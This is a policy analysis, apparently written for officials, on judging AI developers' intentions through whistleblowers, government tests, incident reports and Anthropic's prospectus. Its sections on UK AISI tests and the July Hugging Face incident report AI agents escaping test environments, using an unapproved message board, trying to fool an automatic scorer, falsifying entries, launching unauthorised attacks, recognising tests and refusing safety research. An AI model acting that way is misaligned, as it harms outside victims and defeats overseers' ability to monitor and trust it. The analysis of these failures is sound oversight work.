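| Coxon, September 2026 | Shares two months from vesting | OpenAI, then four months at Anthropic |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Some goodwill at work, though he defended Anthropic's efforts | Anthropic's current safety research |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, October 2026 | Future jobs in the industry, since OpenAI had already fired them | OpenAI's safety work until their dismissal |
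| Company witnesses, October 2026 | Prosecution for lying, or their employer's anger for being too frank | Whatever their own job covered |

The three dismissed researchers lost a lot, but not by choice, so their dismissal isn't a costly signal in Spence's sense. It may even have given them a grudge.

People who leave a developer are not typical of its staff. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 employees think it is reckless, and 20 of those quit and say so. A legislator who hears only from those 20 will hear unanimous criticism, although nine-tenths of the staff disagree. Some people who leave also join competitors. Jan Leike, who complained that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power, went to Anthropic. Others join campaigns. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* describes a 2025 petition by ten former employees and their supporters,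 some of whom backed a lawsuit against OpenAI by Musk, who owns a rival.

Employees who stay have a financial reason to sound calm. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI &amp; Tech Brief*, writes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees include many soon-to-be billionaires. Some may also stay because they sincerely believe a careful person does more good inside. A few criticise their company while still working there. Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics* reports that in 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected to the company's treatment of critics "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". One of those critics, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded documents that amounted to a list of everyone his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including former employees. OpenAI's strategy chief dismissed a similar complaint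 from the advocacy group Encode and questioned who funded the group.

Officials can make some allowance for these biases by looking for what each witness concedes, as Coxon and Hubinger both did.

### Where an employee can report

Three legal routes exist or are pending, and they cover different people and subjects.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | In force since January 2026 |
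| EU AI Office's reporting tool | People with a professional connection to an AI provider | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Open since November 2025 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a specific danger | Pending |

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting warnings only about dangers that meet its definition of catastrophic. The law also protects reports of breaches, which partly addresses this criticism. An employee who knows that her company skipped a test promised in its safety framework can report that without predicting a disaster. But she is protected only if she tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over her or the problem. SB 53 wouldn't protect a resignation post like Coxon's, and as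 a pretraining researcher he might not have qualified anyway.

The European tool accepts anonymous reports through an encrypted system. EU rules against retaliation have covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026, but they may offer little protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

The federal bill would protect the widest range of warnings. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack and told a government body. Current law may not protect that employee, because the danger might not have been a legal violation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed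 nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

New York's councillors are also considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. These rewards would matter only if the fines were large. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, about a seventh of what Kokotajlo put at risk.

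Confidential reports may leave no public trace, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has used these routes. The best-known disclosures by Kokotajlo, Coxon and the three dismissed researchers reached the public through open letters, social media and the press. When California sued OpenAI in November, the Attorney General's office was still appealing for "anyone with information relevant to this case", the Los Angeles Times reports.

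From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports under SB 53. A low number of reports could mean that little is wrong, or that employees are afraid to report or don't know they can. Legislators could ask each large developer how many concerns its staff raised through the anonymous internal process that SB 53 also requires. If employees raised dozens internally and none with the state, legislators could then ask for a record of how the company resolved them.

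## What outside examiners found

Unlike some employees who speak out, outside examiners usually have no shares in the developer and no grudge against it, but they depend on it for almost everything they see. In 2026, officials could read the results of two such examinations: the British government's tests of new models and an inquiry into the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### The UK AI Security Institute

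The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No British law requires developers to submit models to it, so it tests most leading models by agreement with their developers. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI has a reason to be tactful, because a developer that disliked a result could withhold its next model. It has still published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers.

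Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it kept off general sale in April. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes in *That Mythos moment* that AISI's task was to find out whether the model really was a large step up in hacking ability, "not to judge Anthropic's motives".

AISI used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, it has to chain many steps together in a simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates industrial equipment. The April figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest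 models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the May update comes from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Model | Expert-level challenges solved | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 73 percent | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 percent | 2 of 10 attempts | Never |
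| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | – | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the first two models. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and one that succeeds twice could have a rate from about 3 to 56 percent. The challenge scores don't settle the ranking either. Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent in AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5, rather than the earlier 73, so an official could put either model first by choosing which figure to quote.

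AISI openly states the limits of its tests. The ranges had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* makes the same point about GPT-5.5. AISI also capped how much text a model could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, so its scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what it can do.

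These results are evidence against one explanation for Anthropic's delay, that it was a publicity stunt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Officials would have had good reason to suspect a stunt if AISI had found an ordinary model, but this clear improvement makes the warning look sincere, at least about the model's abilities.

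But OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which did about as well in AISI's tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics used this to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. The companies may have handled their models differently because Anthropic was more cautious, or because OpenAI had better safeguards or more computing power to serve customers. Officials can't tell from AISI's scores which explanation is right, but they can infer from the similar results that a difference in danger is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

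### Two sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's filters on hacking switched off, so the rates don't show how often customers would see this behaviour.

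By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that in the company's own tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, and 73 for Sol.

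Both sets of results can be right. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks, while AISI put the model in a situation where an attack could help it finish the job. A company would prefer to publicise its own figure, but officials need both, because an average over ordinary office work can hide bad behaviour in rare situations that matter more.

AISI published its finding 25 days after OpenAI released the system card for Astra. An official trying to judge OpenAI's intentions could ask when the company first saw the result and what it changed in response. If OpenAI had the result before the launch, its response is evidence of how it treats bad news. A result that arrived later could not have influenced the launch.

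### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit models for government testing 30 days before general release. Some already did this. The contents page of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists cybersecurity tests by AISI, by its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by the private company Irregular. British and American government testers had also jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024.

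The order turned a habit into a specific expectation, so policymakers can learn less about a developer's intentions from its participation. Ten days later, the government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Chatham House, a directive of 5 June also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Even a developer that cared nothing for safety would have had good reasons to cooperate with Washington that month. Refusing a test would therefore be stronger evidence of bad intentions than accepting one would be of good intentions.

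American testers also work for a government that buys from AI developers and has disputes with them. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over it, while the company's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos. A developer's willingness to share a model may depend on whether it sees the government as a customer or an opponent, though this doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong. AISI has a different weakness. It tests American models from abroad, and Chatham House points out that limits on foreign access can also shut out safety institutes in allied countries.

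Neither arrangement covers everything a developer builds. The 30 days are counted back from a model's release date, and a model that a company never intends to release doesn't have one. A model of that kind was mainly responsible for the attack in July.

### Three reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published its account first. OpenAI published its own on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published a joint report.

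| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 29 July | 26 August | 26 August |
| Length | A few pages shorter than OpenAI's | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Evidence | Its own systems | Its internal records, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, supplied by OpenAI |
| Subject | The break-in from the victim's side | Events from May to late July, and OpenAI's response | The agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
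| Who could remove material | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the material wasn't public |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not search the company's systems on their own or query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down.

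OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts that its own staff had selected. After the investigators complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. If the company had wanted only the appearance of an inquiry, it could have stopped after the first visit.

The investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in the time they had, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR found no case of the model lying about what it read but could not rule out that it had.

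The reports agree on the main facts. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had often received impossible tasks, and they had found a way to communicate that OpenAI never intended. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR worked from OpenAI's records and OpenAI says METR's work informed its own report. In Goldman's terms, their accounts are only partly independent. Hugging Face's evidence is more independent, and it matched OpenAI's closely enough for the two companies to realise they were investigating the same incident.

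The outside examiners added that roughly 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board and 700 went on to join the attack. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected the common assumption that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI wrote in its report that they were looking for material relevant to their tasks. Some agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, all of them small experiments.

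### What the outsiders could not ask

Almost all of this concerns the agents' intentions. The facts that reveal most about OpenAI's intentions come from its own report. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July staff shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken control of it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

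OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's news report on the findings, *OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) as much as one of security.

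The admission deserves some credit, since it was embarrassing and California's Attorney General later made missed warnings part of his lawsuit. But it doesn't show whether the failure came from incompetence or unwillingness. OpenAI says the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Perhaps nobody told them, or perhaps somebody did and a release schedule made a restart on 7 July attractive. An official would want to know who approved the restart, what that person had read and whether a deadline depended on the tests.

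METR's investigators could not pursue those questions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the incident, whether its planned repairs were adequate and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller inquiry would trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

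OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't public. METR says it disclosed any cuts that were important to its conclusions, but it limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets, when the private version had over 100. METR adds that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Still, like AISI, an examiner that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle.

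A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent inquiry while setting "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes without needing an airline's permission. Such access seems right for the questions about management, but the investigators still learned more about the agents in six days on OpenAI's terms than any official had by then.

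Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. The omission may mean little, since METR's seven agreed questions covered the instructions, but OpenAI didn't answer when Forlini asked about them.

### How long OpenAI took to disclose the attack

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the attack ended |
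|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's main systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing who attacked it | 3 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals strange activity on its own systems | 6 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 8 |
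| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish full reports | 44 |

OpenAI didn't report the incident in the week before 20 July mainly because poor monitoring kept it from noticing. Once it understood what had happened, it told the victim the same day and the public a day later.

The speed of OpenAI's disclosure is only slightly reassuring, because an insincere company would probably have moved quickly too. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. Its investigators had also found traces that led back to OpenAI. Suppose a committed developer in that position would disclose within a day 95 percent of the time, and an uncommitted one 80 percent of the time. An official who had put the chance that OpenAI is committed at 50 percent should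 then raise it only to about 54 percent.

Disclosure of an incident is far more informative when nobody else could have discovered it. If committed developers disclose such incidents 80 percent of the time and uncommitted ones 20 percent, a disclosure raises the same official's estimate from 50 to 80 percent. OpenAI's account of what its agents did in May is closer to this case, because Hugging Face hadn't reported those events and OpenAI found no link between some of them and the July attack. But OpenAI published the account only after the attack had drawn attention to its agents, so it deserves somewhat less credit.

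AISI is a useful comparison because its own tests went wrong that month. According to its technical paper, which Willison quotes, agents in its tests took unauthorised action on the live internet from 25 to 28 July, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions across 122 attempts. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published on 4 August, a week after testing ended, and worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to notify users. It has no product to protect, so a gap of about a week needn't imply that anyone is hiding something.

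Companies also delay disclosure for reasons that protect the public. They may need to fix a flaw before criminals hear about it, police may ask them to wait, and a hasty account is more likely to be wrong. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI and Hugging Face both revised their first accounts. He argues that a dated correction preserves a record of what each company knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change the story silently.

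A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can reward the company for not looking. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. If a similar deadline had covered this kind of incident, OpenAI would have met it easily with a discovery date of 20 July. If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Officials should therefore ask when the first alert came, as well as when the company says it understood what was happening.

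Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Few people had suggested any, and malice would be a strange explanation for a test that went wrong. OpenAI is also one of his company's customers. Hugging Face, as the victim, had no way of knowing whether OpenAI had been willing to slow down its tests after the earlier warnings, which is a separate question from malice.

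### Why tests cannot settle intention

Suppose two developers send AISI identical models, and both models attack a forbidden target in 30 percent of runs. One developer plans to postpone its launch until it has fixed the fault, while the other plans to launch on schedule and mention the result deep in a long system card. AISI's report will be the same for both models, so officials can't use the test to judge the companies until they can see what each one does next.

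Tests are also an imperfect guide to how a model will behave. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who was probably operating it. In July AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and it asks readers to take account of signs that Astra notices when it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass and still behave badly in ordinary use.

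A model may also behave worse than it otherwise would if it wrongly believes it is in a simulation. AISI could not determine how far the agents in its July incident understood that their targets were real people. Testers have tried to make their scenarios more realistic. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, AISI checked whether four models would sabotage safety research, using scenarios the models couldn't reliably tell from real work, and found no confirmed sabotage. Some of the models often refused to help with the research at all, which makes the result harder to interpret.

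Another problem is that the developer decides which version the testers get, for how long and with which filters switched off. Testers need less permission for models whose weights anyone can download. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. With a closed model, officials should ask whether the testers examined the version on sale.

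### Can behavioural tests support what laws ask for?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalize these doubts in a position paper from May, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They say governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't cause a catastrophe. Most of the available evidence comes from testing what the model does. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one, so the tests can't distinguish between them.

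They call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion someone draws from it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are good enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, or to measure bias, but they object to using such tests to claim that something is absent.

To find out how common the problem is, they compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they estimated how much access the required evidence assumes and how much outside testers can normally get. They used a five-step scale that starts with observing behaviour and rises through documents to the inside of the model. There is an "audit gap" when testers can get less access than the evidence assumes. They rated the gap in the EU's AI Act as one that better access could close. They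 gave SB 53 their worst rating because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would take access that testers don't have at scale.

The core of the argument holds if a model conceals its flaw perfectly, but most concealment is probably imperfect, and in those cases tests help. Suppose an official thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw, and a flawed model would pass any single test 90 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, a flawed model would pass 50 in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time. After a perfect record, the official should lower the estimate from 10 percent to well under 0.1 percent.

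But the tests are not independent if a model can recognise them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a flawed model recognises the tests and behaves well on all of them. It then passes all 50 at least 20 percent of the time, and the official's estimate falls only to about 2 percent. Another thousand tests of the same kind would barely lower it further. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that more testing can't close the gap by itself, though a clean record is still some evidence. The estimate would fall further if the model also passed tests it was less likely to recognise, or behaved well in real use.

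The paper's survey of laws is less convincing than its logic. It checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording, and it acknowledges that the ratings depend partly on what testers ought to be able to obtain. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives, so a developer can comply without making that claim, which the paper says nobody can verify. The danger is that legislators will read a compliant document as if it contained that proof.

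Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, such probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Even so, when deception is rare, many of a probe's alarms will be false. If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 97 of them will also flag 99 honest ones, so about half of its alarms will be false.

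They answer several objections. They think the strongest is that evidence from inside a model might be just as fragile, but more persuasive because it looks scientific. To address this, they would require three kinds of evidence to agree: a probe, a test that disables parts of the model to see whether its safe behaviour depends on them, and a comparison of the model before and after its safety training. They admit that using all three isn't yet practical for the largest models. If trials fail, they want governments to ask developers for more modest claims.

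Even a perfect reading of a model's internals would not reveal its owner's plans, but one term of the proposed trial does bear on them. The independent tester would publish a report whether or not it could reproduce the company's evidence, and the company could not negotiate a lower pass mark. Agreeing to this would be much riskier for a developer that expected to fail, or wanted to choose which results the public saw, than for one confident in its evidence.

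## Anthropic's prospectus and the federal consumer inquiry

Outside testers mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has less choice about what to disclose, because it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company to investors.

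Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June and published its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October. It added its third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range on 10 November. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion.

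### Why a false prospectus is riskier than a false blog post

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they checked the document with reasonable care. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counts 22 such banks, each of which had its own reason to ask whether Anthropic's statements were true.

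Investors' claims could be much larger than any fine for breaking a safety promise in California. If a false statement came to light and caused Anthropic's shares to fall to $73, which is $10 below the offer price, investors could claim up to $10 a share, or $9.8 billion in all. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But the law behind these claims only compensates investors for a fall below the offer price, so they can't claim anything while the shares trade above $83. They must also show that their shares came from the offering, which gets harder as employees and early investors sell theirs on the same exchange.

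The law protects investors, so it covers safety only where it affects the value of the shares. A danger to other people that would never reduce profits might not be material. But a danger to others usually threatens an AI company's profits too, because a catastrophe would bring lawsuits and new laws.

### Why the list of warnings is so long

Companies must describe their main risks, and doing so also protects them, because an investor who has read that a model might cause a disaster can't easily claim later that the company hid the possibility. Lawyers include nearly every risk because leaving one out could cost the company billions, while adding an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, which also quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, saying that sprawling lists are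 common. A company with no interest in safety would hire similar lawyers and publish a similar list, which is known in signalling theory as pooling.

A company takes a legal risk if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse users' data when it allegedly knew they already had.

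Officials should therefore pay most attention to what a prospectus reports about the past and present. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It also said the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Internal records could prove either statement false, but no evidence could disprove a warning that AI "could" be catastrophic.

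### Purpose and catastrophe

Anthropic says it exists to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity" and calls this its Company Purpose. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counts 42 uses of the term and notes that the company says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose. The idea has changed little over the years. Willison (2026) quotes a 2021 charter that promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and later versions that refer to its "long term benefit".

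A purpose this broad could justify launching a model early to speed up medical research or holding it back to prevent an attack. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stated purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

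The warnings about catastrophe are blunter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. The company adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. This is useful for legislators to know because fines and damages can't deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for.

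Anthropic also concedes that its models may notice when it is testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Reuters saw this passage in a draft of the prospectus in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

### Three passages beside the public statements

Investors and officials often want to hear opposite things from an AI developer, since investors may worry that it will sacrifice sales for safety and officials may worry that it won't. If the developer describes its plans differently to each, the differences show what it thinks each audience wants to hear.

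The public statements below come from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), from Nolan, and from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes the passage on incidents, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes the passage on competitors.

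| Subject | To investors | To the public | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting outside its limits | The recent cybersecurity incidents are an example of what autonomous AI can do | In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents | They agree |
| The chance of catastrophe | AI "could" pose existential risks | Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent | The prospectus is softer |
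| Slowing down | Anthropic's models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that "do not adopt similar constraints" | Anthropic will pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" | They partly conflict |

The agreement about the incidents is weak evidence of candour, because they were already public and leaving them out would have invited lawsuits.

The 10 to 25 percent probability is Amodei's personal estimate, and a company may reasonably decline to adopt it. But it would probably affect an investor more than the word "could" does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as Zvi, thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that it wants to sound like a normal company.

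The conflict over slowing down matters most to officials. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let evaluators in on its own, but will pace the frontier in other ways only if the whole industry does. That matches its current Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced a promise to pause. On listing day, however, Amodei stated no condition about rivals when he promised to take as long as safety required, and he added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

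The chief executive made that promise the day after Anthropic set the share price, so the first buyers didn't rely on it. Investors can still sue over his later statements, but they have to prove that he made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and courts often dismiss general assurances as too vague to mislead anyone. Officials could ask Anthropic to repeat the promise in its first annual report and to state the conditions under which it would hold back a model while a rival went ahead. If the lawyers add a condition about competitors, officials will know that the promise he made on listing day was incomplete.

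Anthropic was also less forthcoming about its spending on safety. In September it said that safety work had used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. One week is a small sample. The draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure. A figure there would have been more useful because investors could sue if it was misleading.

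### Do the warnings mean anything?

The Los Angeles Times column argues that writing good intentions into an official document doesn't make them permanent. No warning in the prospectus obliges Anthropic to hold back a model. The opposing argument is that few companies, if any, have told investors that their product might contribute to human extinction. Reuters called this disclosure extraordinary, according to Hindustan Times. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

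Both views can be right, since a company can be candid about a danger without promising to do anything about it. The warnings are still poor evidence of intention. If 95 percent of committed developers and 90 percent of uncommitted ones would include a warning about catastrophe, an official who initially saw a 50 percent chance that Anthropic was committed should raise that estimate only to about 51 percent.

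One sentence in the prospectus's risk factors is more informative. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic told investors in October that it had recently delayed a training run "for more than a month" to protect its model weights from theft. The post treats this as the same delay Amodei announced publicly on 30 November, which is likely given the dates and reasons. If so, Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the announcement and disclosed it while it still had shares to sell.

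Disclosing a delay to investors went against the company's interest, and a false disclosure could have led to lawsuits. The blogger, who is otherwise scornful, accepts that the company delayed something, but objects that no outsider saw the original start date or can verify the new one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about earlier pauses at the leading developers. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

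In its amendment of 10 November, Anthropic made another statement about the present, saying that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged the company to disclose this early, because investors would have had a strong complaint if it had sold them shares and declared the threshold met a month later.

### Who controls Anthropic

The prospectus also shows who could make Anthropic keep a promise, or break one. The company has five classes of shares.

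| Class | Who holds it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the total |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
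| E | Employees who aren't founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |
| N | Mostly strategic partners | No vote unless the law requires one |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can direct its 50.1 percent. The trust, which has five trustees, has formal power because a board majority can replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It can therefore check the founders only if most employees don't side with them.

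Founder control can end, though accounts differ on when. International Business Times Australia describes a 450-day transition that starts after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, which makes about a year and a half in total. The Los Angeles Times reports about three years. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, and he considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

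This structure protects the founders from investors. Anthropic warns that it may lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. Officials should be unsympathetic if Anthropic blames shareholders for a rushed launch, because shareholders can't outvote the founders. The structure also gives outsiders no way to insist on caution. If four founders decide to race, the public has to hope that the trust objects and that the staff support the trust.

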